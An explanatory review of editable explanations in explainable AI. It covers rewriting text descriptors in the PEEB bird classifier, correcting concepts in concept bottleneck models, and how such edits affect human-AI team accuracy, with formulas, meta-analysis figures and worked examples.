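# Editable explanations and human-AI team accuracy: letting users correct a classifier's text descriptors, concepts or image regions

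## What is an editable explanation, and what counts as a gain in team accuracy?

An editable explanation is an account of a model's prediction that the user can change, with the change feeding back into the prediction. The idea comes from explainable AI, the field that studies how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Users can read most explanations in that field but not change them. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Editable XAI* that a user who spots a mistake in such an explanation cannot correct it.

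Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a misclassified photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, which is deep blue above and rust-red on the throat and breast. The paper's classifier, also called PEEB, chooses among 200 species that do not include the Eastern Bluebird, and it labels the photograph Indigo Bunting, a similar blue bird. As an explanation, it displays boxes around the parts of the bird, each paired with a phrase that describes that part in an Indigo Bunting and a score for how well the two match. A birder can see that some of the phrases do not fit the bird in the photograph.

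### What the user can change

The birder could, for example, change a text descriptor, a phrase describing a visible feature of a class. Pham and colleagues copied the Indigo Bunting's phrases, rewrote the ones for the throat and wings to match a birding website's description of the Eastern Bluebird, and added the edited set to the list as a 201st species. The classifier then labelled the photograph correctly without retraining.

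Other classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, mark concepts as present or absent before they predict a label. A concept is a named feature, such as "striped chest". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which one function, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values and a second function, f, turns that list into the label. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)) and depends on the photograph only through the concepts. Suppose such a model has marked "rusty throat" as absent in the bluebird photograph. The user switches the value to present, and f recomputes the label from the corrected list. This concept correction, which the research literature calls an intervention, can change the prediction to another label on the model's list, but unlike rewriting descriptors, it cannot add a species.

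The user can also change which part of the image the model relies on. If the classifier used the leaves behind the bird, or only the bird's back, the user can direct it to the throat. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built an interface for this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. The user picks squares from a seven-by-seven grid over the photograph, and the classifier predicts again from those squares.

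How long an edit lasts matters as much as what it changes. Choosing squares on a grid is a single-case edit because it affects only one photograph's prediction. The new bluebird descriptors are a lasting edit because the classifier will compare every later photograph with them too. Concept corrections have usually been single-case. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, object that systems applied each correction once and then discarded it. They add a memory that stores the correction with the model's internal encoding of the image and reapplies it when a later image has a similar enough encoding. The user makes the same correction with or without this memory, and only the system's handling of it differs. Chen and colleagues go further and let users rewrite the rules that govern all of a model's predictions.

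A study can score a single-case edit on the case in hand, because a mistake affects only that decision. A mistaken lasting edit can also affect many decisions that the user never sees. For example, adding an Eastern Bluebird to the list could make the classifier mislabel photographs of Indigo Buntings that it used to get right. A fair test of a lasting edit therefore needs fresh inputs, including some that the model classified correctly before the edit.

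### Editing the explanation and editing the input

Users can also change a prediction by changing the image. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from correcting a concept, using an example from skin-cancer screening, where dots on the skin are one of the signs clinicians look for. If the model reports dots on unmarked skin, the user can set that concept to absent, which the paper calls confirmation. If the model misses dots that are there, the user can digitally enhance them until the model detects them, which the paper calls manipulation. Unlike confirmation, manipulation alters the image used as evidence, even when the purpose is to bring out something true.

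Several studies with "interactive" or "edit" in their titles have people edit the input rather than the explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people menus for recolouring parts of a bird and showed them how the prediction and explanation changed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) asked participants to reword hotel reviews to lower the confidence of a model that separates genuine reviews from fake ones. Both exercises teach people how a model behaves, but neither yields a better answer about the original input, since a bluebird with a wing painted red is no longer evidence about the species in the photograph. Neither team set out to measure whether people classified more accurately. The grid of image squares is a borderline case because it resembles cropping, but it belongs with the explanation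 edits because the user leaves the pixels unchanged and chooses only which pixels count towards the prediction.

Koh and colleagues caution that correcting a concept changes a value inside the model, not the thing the value describes. They imagine a model that grades knee arthritis partly from swelling. Correcting the swelling value can improve the grade because swelling goes along with arthritis, even if producing swelling in a real knee would not cause the disease. A correction therefore gives the model more accurate information about the case, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the facts were different.

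### Where the question comes from

Koh and colleagues had already found in 2020 that correcting a model's concepts in simulation raises accuracy. The question about people and image regions comes from Pham and colleagues, who suggested in their closing discussion that users could edit PEEB's bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where the model has located each part, "to improve the human-AI team accuracy". They did not test the idea. They cited a study by Nguyen and colleagues for it, whose full title includes the warning that guiding the machine "does not always improve" a team's accuracy. The two papers share a senior author.

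PEEB as published would also need some rebuilding before users could change its label by moving a box, because it computes the boxes and the label in parallel from the same internal features. By the definition above, PEEB's phrases are editable but its boxes are static.

### Team accuracy and complementarity

Team accuracy (T) is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with a model's help. H is the accuracy of the person alone, and M is the accuracy of the model alone. Complementarity means that T is higher than both H and M. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) treats complementarity as the proper goal of combining people and AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy, and uses "augmentation" for the looser condition that T is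 higher than H.

Augmentation is the weaker result because a person can achieve it by copying a more accurate model. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy for several tasks. In one task, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's help, but would have scored 73% by accepting every label the model gave. In the bird task, the model again scored 73% and people alone scored 81%, but together they reached 90%, which they could not have done by copying the model. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

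Augmentation is the right standard in some settings. If the law or a safety rule requires a human decision, the model can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is between the human with the model and the human without it. Some errors are also so harmful that having a person catch a few of them justifies a small loss in average accuracy. But a claim that editing makes teams accurate should normally be tested by comparing the team with the model alone.

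It should face several other conditions too. A study of editing ideally measures five things:

- the person alone;
- the model alone;
- the person with the model's label and nothing else;
- the person with the label and a static explanation;
- the person with the label and an editable explanation.

The difference in accuracy between people working alone and the label-only group is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the label-only and static groups is the effect of the explanation. Only the difference between the static and editable groups measures the effect of editing, and even this is slightly confounded, because people who can edit tend to look at the case for longer and see several predictions instead of one. A study that compares the editable group with unaided people combines all of these effects, so it could show a large gain even if editing contributed nothing.

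"The model alone" needs care as well. A model built to have editable parts may be less accurate than one that is not. On CUB-200, the standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' best concept bottleneck model mislabelled 19.9% of test images and an ordinary neural network 17.5%. Corrections have to win back those 2.4 points before they achieve anything that switching models would not. Skirzyński and colleagues build this into their measure of gain, which is the accuracy of the concept model after corrections minus the accuracy of a black-box model, i.e. one that offers no concepts to check:

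Gain = accuracy of f after corrections − accuracy of the black-box model

The result of that formula depends on who makes the corrections. Many experiments use oracle corrections, which insert the dataset's recorded value in place of a real person's judgement. The result is then the accuracy the model could reach with a user who never made mistakes, so it is not a team accuracy.

### The break-even rule

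User studies often ask for something simpler than a label. The participant sees the model's prediction and accepts or rejects it, and the decision counts as right if the participant accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. Whether this beats the model depends on three numbers. Let a be the frequency with which the model is right, r the share of right predictions that users accept, and w the share of wrong predictions that they reject. Right predictions contribute a·r to decision accuracy and wrong ones contribute (1 − a)·w, so

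decision accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

A user who always accepted would score a. The user's judgement therefore helps only if

a·r + (1 − a)·w > a

Moving the terms in r to the right gives (1 − a)·w > a·(1 − r). The left side is the errors that users catch, and the right side is the correct predictions that they throw away. Solving for a,

a < w / (1 − r + w)

Users who accept 90% of right predictions and reject 60% of wrong ones are fairly good judges, but they lower accuracy if the model is right more often than the limit of 0.6 / 0.7, or 85.7%. If the model is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 predictions these users reject 95 of the 950 right ones and catch 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Their decisions are right 88.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the model alone.

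The rule matters because researchers often test people on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which sets a at 0.5 whatever the model's real accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did this, so always accepting would have scored 50% in their study. Their participants who saw static explanations accepted 85.2% of right predictions and rejected 60.1% of wrong ones, for 72.7% overall. The break-even limit for those rates is 0.80, but PEEB is right on 88.8% of CUB-200 test images after training on that dataset. With a classifier that accurate, the same rates would give a decision accuracy of about 82%, some six points below always accepting. The rates might not hold, because people who meet few errors may become readier to accept, which would raise r and lower w. A balanced test measures how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones, so its overall score does not directly predict their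 decision accuracy with a model in ordinary use.

Rejecting a label is also easier than supplying the right one. In a task with 200 species, a user who rightly rejects "Indigo Bunting" still has to name the bird. If users name the right species for a share s of the errors they catch, w in the limit becomes w·s. With the same 90% and 60%, and s = 0.5, the limit drops from 0.857 to 0.75.

Editing could raise team accuracy in two ways. It could help users tell right predictions from wrong ones, which raises r or w, or it could correct the prediction, which raises a. A study's design determines which of these effects it can detect. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to judge the model's original label, so a better label obtained by editing could affect measured team accuracy only by influencing that judgement.

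### The general record of human-AI teams

Three research syntheses examine how well people and AI systems perform together. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the model alone and the two together. The same researchers later built a pipeline of AI agents that finds, reads and pools new studies as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools classification experiments from 27 articles and separates the effect of explanations from that of advice.

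The syntheses report results as standardised differences, meaning the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative value means the first-named condition did worse.

| Comparison | Synthesis | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020–2023 studies | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
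| Team against the better of person and model | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020–2023 studies | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, generative AI | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Team against the better of person and model | Vaccaro and colleagues, generative AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Label with static explanation against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
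| Label with static explanation against label only | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

So the usual outcome is augmentation without complementarity, for both older and generative systems. The negative figure for generative AI comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI on its own. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The 2024 synthesis is more relevant to bird classifiers, since the later one excludes simple predictive models.

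Results vary considerably around these averages. In the 2024 synthesis, the effect was −0.27 for tasks that asked people to choose among fixed options, as classification does. Teams outperformed both the person and the model when people alone did better than the model (0.46), but fell short of the model when it was stronger (−0.54). This is consistent with the break-even rule, since a person's mistaken rejections lower team accuracy more when the model is more accurate.

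Static explanations add very little to the label alone. Haag's estimate, which compares people who had an explanation with people who had only the label, is 0.09. Without the studies at high risk of bias, it falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the generative-AI synthesis, people gained more over working alone when the AI supplied an explanation, but this is weaker evidence than Haag's because it compares different experiments with one another, and the researchers call it exploratory. Because static explanations add so little, a study that finds an editable explanation better than a static one has probably found it better than the label alone by a similar amount.

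One reason to expect editing to do better than this record is that it divides the labour. In most of the pooled decision experiments, the person and the model each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between them. In a concept correction, the person judges whether the throat is rusty and the model infers the species from that. However, only three experiments in the 2024 synthesis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The later synthesis also links division of labour to better results relative to the stronger partner alone, though it cannot show that the division caused them.

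Two-way exchange between the person and the AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gained 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone when they could interact with an AI model. Some of the gain persisted on problems the AI could not solve by itself, where it cannot have come from copying the AI's answers. In a second dataset, where only the AI gave advice, teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. The paper uses "synergy" to mean improvement over the person alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation.

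Feedback may also improve team accuracy, but editing may provide less of it than it seems to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and found that only 10 had told any of their participants the correct answer after each case. Explanations without such feedback were associated with teams doing worse than the better partner, with an estimate of −0.31. The estimate for explanations with feedback was 0.30, but it came from just 24 results, its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. A user who edits an explanation sees whether the prediction changes, but this shows only how the model reacts to the edit, and the user still has to judge whether the new label is right.

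## How does rewriting a text descriptor change a classifier?

Rewriting a text descriptor changes one of the numbers a classifier sums to score a class. The bird classifier PEEB sums twelve such numbers for each species, one each for the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat. Pham and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the twelve descriptors for every species, such as "stout, conical, and orange" for the cardinal's beak.

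### How PEEB scores a species

PEEB compares phrases with photographs by converting both into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a phrase or a patch of an image. Training adjusts the network so that a phrase and a patch that belong together get similar lists. PEEB measures this similarity with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A higher value means a closer match.

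The classification then takes five steps:

1. An image encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the photograph.
2. For each of the twelve part names, such as "throat", PEEB selects the patch embedding that is most similar to the embedding of that name.
3. A small network converts the twelve selected embeddings into a form that PEEB can compare with the descriptors.
4. PEEB takes the dot product of each part's embedding with the embedding of the species' phrase for that part, and adds up the twelve results.
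5. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

If s₁ to s₁₂ are the embeddings of the parts in the photograph and t₁(c) to t₁₂(c) are the embeddings of the phrases for species c, then

score(c) = s₁·t₁(c) + s₂·t₂(c) + … + s₁₂·t₁₂(c)

Editing a descriptor changes only one of the t terms. PEEB selects patches using part names that are the same for every species, so it compares the new phrase with the same patch as the old one. PEEB doesn't use the species name in the calculation or store separate weights for each species. Twelve phrases are therefore enough to define a class, so a user can add a class without retraining.

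### The bluebird edit in numbers

The new Eastern Bluebird class differs from the Indigo Bunting only in its phrases for the throat and wings. The other ten phrases add the same amount to both species' scores, whatever the photograph. The difference between the two scores is therefore

score(bluebird) − score(bunting) = gain in throat match + gain in wings match

In Pham and colleagues' photograph, the match score for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74. The new class also outscored the other 199 species. When PEEB converted the 201 scores into probabilities, the bluebird got 4.45%, which is low but about nine times what it would get if all classes were equally likely.

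One photograph cannot show how many other Eastern Bluebirds would be assigned to the new class, or how many Indigo Buntings would lose their correct label. Female bluebirds might not match the new phrases, because the website description that Pham and colleagues followed applies to males and PEEB has only one phrase per part for each class. A bunting loses its correct label whenever its throat and wings match the new phrases slightly better overall than the Indigo Bunting phrases.

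Larger tests suggest that text alone defines a species much less reliably than the example implies. Pham and colleagues pre-trained PEEB on Bird-11K, which covers nearly all the world's bird species, so the model may already have seen the Eastern Bluebird even though it was new to the list of 200. The pre-trained model classified 64.33% of CUB-200 test images correctly. When the researchers removed all the CUB-200 species from pre-training, so that the model had only descriptors for those birds, accuracy fell to 17.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

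PEEB is also more accurate when it has learned from similar birds. In another test, it was trained further on some CUB-200 species and tested on others. It was right 44.66% of the time when the test species had close relatives in the training set, and 20.31% when they did not.

### Does the classifier use the text?

An edit can change a prediction only if the prediction depends on the text, and displaying descriptors next to a label does not guarantee that it does. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, introduced an earlier classifier with editable descriptors. It uses CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet. The usual way to classify with CLIP is to compare the image with the name of each class. Menon and Vondrick instead had GPT-3 list visible features of each class and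 averaged the matches:

score(c) = (1 / number of descriptors) × sum of the matches between the image and each descriptor

Menon and Vondrick's method compares each descriptor with the whole image. Every descriptor includes the class name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". They kept the name because many descriptions are relative. A long tail on a mouse, for example, is still shorter than a short tail on an elephant. On CUB-200, their method beat the class name alone by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP.

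Pham and colleagues tested how much each classifier relied on its descriptors by replacing every descriptor with one from another, arbitrarily chosen species. They ran the test on Menon and Vondrick's method with and without class names.

| Descriptors | Menon and Vondrick, with names | Menon and Vondrick, without names | PEEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.78% | 5.89% | 64.33% |
| Shuffled | 52.88% | 0.59% | 0.88% |

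When the prompts included class names, shuffling the descriptors lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method by less than one point. Even with the wrong descriptors, the method was slightly more accurate than CLIP with the name alone (52.02%), so about half of the small benefit of adding descriptors did not depend on their being right. A user who corrected a phrase in this system would usually see the same label as before. PEEB, which does not use class names, dropped almost to chance when its descriptors were shuffled.

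Some edits do work, though. Menon and Vondrick found that their system recognised mainly Western weddings, partly because GPT-3 had listed a groom in a tuxedo as a feature. They wrote alternative sets of descriptors with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and had the system choose "wedding" if any set scored highest. Accuracy on weddings from other cultures rose substantially. But they wrote these edits themselves, for a failure they had already diagnosed, and tested them on images they had collected to study it. Keeping several sets of descriptors for one class could also cover both male and female bluebirds.

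Descriptors also matter more when the class name gives CLIP little information. Menon and Vondrick added photographs of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP's training, to a set of 50,000 other images. Searching with descriptors found all the Wordle images within the top ten results, while searching with the name found none.

The shuffling test shows that PEEB's predictions depend on the phrases, but not that PEEB uses them according to their ordinary meaning. If PEEB had learned to treat each phrase as an arbitrary code for a species, shuffling the phrases would reduce its accuracy just as much.

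### When a true descriptor makes things worse

That possibility is a practical concern because many of the phrases are false. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptors for 20 CUB-200 species by hand and counted the phrases with at least one factual error. Every species had some, and on average 45% of the phrases needed correcting. The error rate was 60% for backs and wings and 20% for legs. They do not explain how they chose the 20 species.

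They then tried to fix the text by collecting descriptions of 183 CUB-200 species from the birding website AllAboutBirds and having GPT-4 revise its original phrases to match them. They did not retrain PEEB. Simply swapping in the revised phrases did not improve accuracy, so they looked for descriptors to which PEEB responded correctly and replaced the phrases for 17 species. Accuracy on those species rose by an average of 10.8 points, and accuracy on all of CUB-200 rose from 64.33% to 65.14%.

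A user should not expect a 10.8-point gain from correcting a descriptor, because Pham and colleagues picked the 17 species after examining how the model responded. They also do not report whether they used the same photographs to pick the species and to measure the gain. If every species had the same number of test photographs, a 10.8-point gain on 17 of 200 species would raise overall accuracy by about 0.92 points, but the actual increase was 0.81. The difference could be because the edits made the model mislabel a few more photographs of other species, or just because the species have unequal numbers of photographs.

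Pham and colleagues blame training for the failure of the wholesale revision. GPT-4 described the Blue Bunting's blue belly as "soft, creamy white". It used the same phrase for the Blue-breasted Quail, whose belly should be cinnamon, and for a flycatcher whose belly should be yellow. Training rewarded PEEB for matching all three bellies to that phrase, so it learned to associate "creamy white" with colors that a person would not describe that way.

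Correcting a descriptor in PEEB could lower the score of the right species. Pham and colleagues never trained the text encoder, so the embedding of the wrong descriptor "soft, creamy white" stayed fixed while training moved the image embeddings of the Blue Bunting's blue belly towards it. If a user changes the descriptor to "pure blue", the text embedding changes too, and training may have moved the bellies of other birds towards the new one. A real Blue Bunting could then match its corrected descriptor less closely than it matched the wrong one.

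A false phrase cannot distinguish between species that share it, but it could identify a species very well if no other species has it. Correcting a unique false phrase would therefore probably do the most harm. Pham and colleagues did not test this directly, and they give no figures for how many species got worse under the full revision. But another of their results fits the idea. When PEEB used only the part least often visible in the photographs, it still identified 37.02% of CUB-200 images correctly. A birder could seldom pick one species out of 200 from a description of one body part. PEEB may be able to because the embedding of a patch also carries information about the rest of the image, which would let PEEB match a phrase about one part to the whole bird. The box that PEEB draws for the nape, for example, misses it in about two-thirds of photographs.

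A user therefore can't tell from reading a descriptor whether correcting it will help, and has to test the edit on photographs with known labels. Retraining on accurate descriptors might remove the problem, but Pham and colleagues considered it too expensive to correct the text for some 11,000 species. They also ran the shuffling and revision tests only on the pre-trained model. The version that reaches 88.8% was trained further on CUB-200's labels with GPT-4's descriptors, and that training may have strengthened any codes.

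### Negation, word binding and hidden parts

Some accurate edits may fail even if the training text was perfect. Pham and colleagues warn that PEEB's text encoder does not handle negation or words such as "and" and "or". If a user separates two similar species by writing "no white wing bars" for one of them, the embedding of that phrase may be close to that of "white wing bars". The edit would then raise that species' score on photos of birds that have the bars. Describing what is there, for example "plain brown wings", is safer.

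The encoder also has trouble with word binding, or tracking which adjective belongs to which noun. PEEB avoids some of this by giving each part its own phrase, so the encoder cannot swap the colours of a blue back and a red breast. It can still confuse words within a phrase. GPT-4 described the cardinal's wings as "red with black and white accents", which the encoder may not reliably distinguish from black and white wings with red accents. Words with two meanings also cause errors. Menon and Vondrick found that describing a jaguar as a "stocky cat" made CLIP favour stock photographs.

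Hidden parts cause a separate problem because PEEB selects a patch for every part, even those out of view, and that patch can still add to the score. In a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird taken from behind, the rusty throat is hidden, but PEEB would still compare some other patch with the throat phrase. The choice between bluebird and bunting would then depend on the wings and on a throat score computed from that other patch.

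Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,253 such photographs for *RealBirdID*, all of which users of the nature website iNaturalist could not identify to species. In some, the view was blocked or the image was poor, and in others only the bird's call would have settled the matter. The models they tested were barely better than chance at separating these photographs from identifiable ones. Better descriptors cannot supply a feature that the photograph does not contain, so the classifier should decline to name a species.

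### What happens when people edit descriptors

No published user study appears to have compared people who can edit a classifier's text descriptors with people who can only read them. Menon and Vondrick, like Pham and colleagues, made the edits themselves as demonstrations, and neither paper measured team accuracy.

The closest thing to a user study is on object detection, where a model must locate objects in an image as well as name them. Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, gave six users a detector and the description "a jet plane". The users had three rounds to adjust the description so that the detector would find fighter jets and ignore other aircraft. They could add text or name features to remove. The system removed features by subtracting 0.3 times their average embedding from the description's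 embedding, rather than by inserting the word "not", because such models handle negation badly. Users could also untick words on a list of concepts that a separate tool had extracted from the description's embedding.

The researchers tested the detector on 75 images and measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects without false alarms. With the original description, the detector scored 0.149. The table shows the average change from that score.

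| What users changed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | −0.7% | −3.4% | −6.7% |
| Removed features | +0.7% | +3.6% | −8.7% |
| Added text and removed features | +2.0% | +2.7% | −3.4% |
| Unticked concepts | +12.8% | +17.4% | +16.8% |
| All three | +13.4% | +14.8% | +13.4% |

When users wrote in their own words, they did not reliably improve the detector, and by the third round they had made it worse on average. Some sensible edits lowered the score, such as removing "airline company logo" or adding "sharp-pointed nose head", even though fighter jets do have sharper noses than airliners. The best results came from unticking words that don't describe a jet, such as "another", "seen" and "reminds". This suggests that seeing what the embedding contained helped users more than their knowledge of aircraft did.

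The study is too small to support strong conclusions. Its only target was fighter jets, the test set contained just 41 of them, and a second detector found none correctly with any description. All six users unticked the same words when that was the only change available, so the unticking row shows one series of edits rather than six independent ones. Kim and colleagues also measured only the detector. Nobody used its output to make a decision, so the results don't measure team accuracy.

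People can also leave the wording to a language model. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), the person who decides what a visual concept should cover comments on images that raters misjudged, and a language model proposes changes to the written definition. This suits subjective concepts, for which that person's judgement is the standard. A bird's species does not depend on the user's opinion, so a species definition can match the user's view exactly and still be wrong.

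### How well current multimodal models identify birds

A user may not need an editable classifier if a general multimodal model (one that accepts both images and text) identifies birds better, but such a model's accuracy depends heavily on how it is tested. *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on the 200 bird species in CUB-200 without any training on the dataset. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right 59.88% of the time when it first answered freely and then matched its answer to the list of species, but only 40.08% of the time when it had to choose from the list directly. Pham and colleagues had earlier got 69.40% from GPT-4V by giving it the species names and the same descriptors as PEEB. That was about five percentage points more than PEEB's 64.33% before its final training.

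Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, report 85.60% accuracy on CUB-200 for a multimodal model trained on the dataset and 93.10% for the best specialised classifier. PEEB reaches 88.8%, so edits to its text would have to raise its accuracy by more than four points to match the specialised classifier.

Naming birds without a short list of candidates is much harder. On the identifiable photographs in *RealBirdID*, which cover 3,442 species, GPT-5 named 10.4% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%, although both got the genus right about half the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found a similar pattern across many kinds of animal. The 18 models it tested averaged 72.5% at identifying the phylum, the broadest grouping tested, and 12.3% at giving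 the scientific name.

Newer models are better at recognizing the features that descriptors mention. Yu and colleagues asked models to choose the colour of each part of a CUB-200 bird from a list. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the dataset's recorded colour for 70.71% of throats and 50.72% of wings, up from 60.23% and 29.21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pham and colleagues rewrote the bluebird's descriptors for these same two parts. A person who can see the wings clearly may still be able to add useful information.

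A user can easily tell a multimodal model about those wings by typing a sentence, but the model may give the sentence too much weight. When Yu and colleagues added misleading text to yes-or-no questions about CUB-200 species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.49% to 28.69%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A user's mistaken description could therefore change an answer that the model would have got right from the photograph alone.

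## How does correcting a concept change a prediction, and when does it fail?

Correcting a concept changes what a classifier has recorded about one photograph, but not how it defines the species. In simulations, such corrections can greatly reduce error. But these corrections came from dataset labels, which include details a person could not see in the photograph. In later experiments, accurate corrections sometimes made predictions worse.

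### From concepts to a label

A concept bottleneck model has an encoder (g), which predicts the concepts, and a predictor (f), which predicts the label from them. Each concept value usually lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the concept is present. When a user corrects a value, the system reruns f but not g, so the other values stay the same even if the correction makes them implausible.

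*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear predictor, which is a common choice. The predictor multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results, so switching a concept from 0 to 1 changes the score by that concept's weight. If the weight is close to zero, the correction barely changes the score.

Koh and colleagues' bird model also has a linear predictor, with 112 concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. In two of the versions they trained, g gets 3.4% of concept values wrong, or nearly four per photograph on average. A user who opens the list will often find several mistakes and may fix only some of them.

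### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns separately to predict labels from the concept values recorded in the dataset. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

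label error + λ × concept error

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If it is small, g can depart from a concept's ordinary meaning whenever that improves the label prediction.

The choice affects corrections because f works best on the kind of values it learned from. A correction inserts a value like those in the dataset, and an independently trained f learned from such values. A sequentially trained f may have adapted to g's errors. If g often mistakenly predicts a rusty throat for Indigo Buntings, f can learn to treat that prediction as a weak sign of a bunting. A user who corrects the throat then removes evidence f was using to identify the bird.

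The results on CUB-200 fit this account:

| Model | Error without corrections | Effect of oracle corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | Largest improvement |
| Sequential | 24.3% | Smaller improvement |
| Joint | 19.9% | No improvement |
| Joint, with concept values kept between 0 and 1 | 22.4% | Improvement |
| Ordinary neural network | 17.5% | Has no concepts to correct |

Koh and colleagues suspected that the joint model failed partly because of the improvised rule they used to set corrected values. In the sequential model and the first joint model, f receives raw scores that have no upper or lower limit, so no particular number means "present". They used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections worked better when they trained a joint model on values between 0 and 1, although that model made more errors before any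 corrections.

The most accurate concept model was therefore the one that corrections did not help. A team that wants to use corrections would more likely start from the independent model, which is 6.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that corrections generally work best after independent training. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that no method has become standard. The people in Bogani and colleagues' study benefited only under certain conditions, even though their model was trained independently, the method that generally makes corrections most effective.

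### How a true correction can break a right answer

Even with a well-trained predictor, fixing one mistake can turn a right label into a wrong one. Suppose a model has two concepts, a and b, and computes

score = 3a − 2b + 0.5

For the photograph in question, a positive score gives the right label. Neither concept is actually present, but g has marked both as present.

| What the user corrects | a | b | Score | Label |
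|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Right |
| Only a | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | Wrong |
| Only b | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | Right |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |

The two mistakes partly cancel out, because the false a adds 3 to the score and the false b subtracts 2. If a user corrects only a, the error in b is no longer offset, and the prediction becomes worse than if the user had done nothing. This happens even though the user judged the photograph accurately and f gives the right label when the whole list is right. The user also cannot detect the problem by watching the label, because a true correction can change it to either the right label or the wrong one.

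Correcting every concept can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one. If the constant were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the score would be 0.5 before any correction, which gives the right label, and −0.5 after full correction, which gives the wrong one. This can happen when the listed concepts do not fully determine the label, so f mislabels some cases even when every concept is correct.

One remedy, described by Knab and colleagues, is to use systems that learn which concepts tend to occur together and update the related ones when the user changes one. If such a system had learned that a and b usually appear together, it could lower b when the user switched a off, but if the user was wrong about a, this could make b wrong too.

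### The oracle experiments of 2020

The claim that corrections raise accuracy began with two simulations by Koh and colleagues. One used knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis. The researchers reduced the grades to four levels, from 0 to 3. The model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and then the grade. The simulation replaced the predicted concepts with the recorded ones in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on validation data.

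Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. This error is the typical distance from the true grade, with large misses counting more. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others, but it was more accurate than them once all ten concepts were correct. Correcting concepts slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, which the researchers included as a control.

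Most of the recorded concept values came from a single radiologist, while at least two radiologists had read each X-ray to grade it. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said they would need studies with people to show it.

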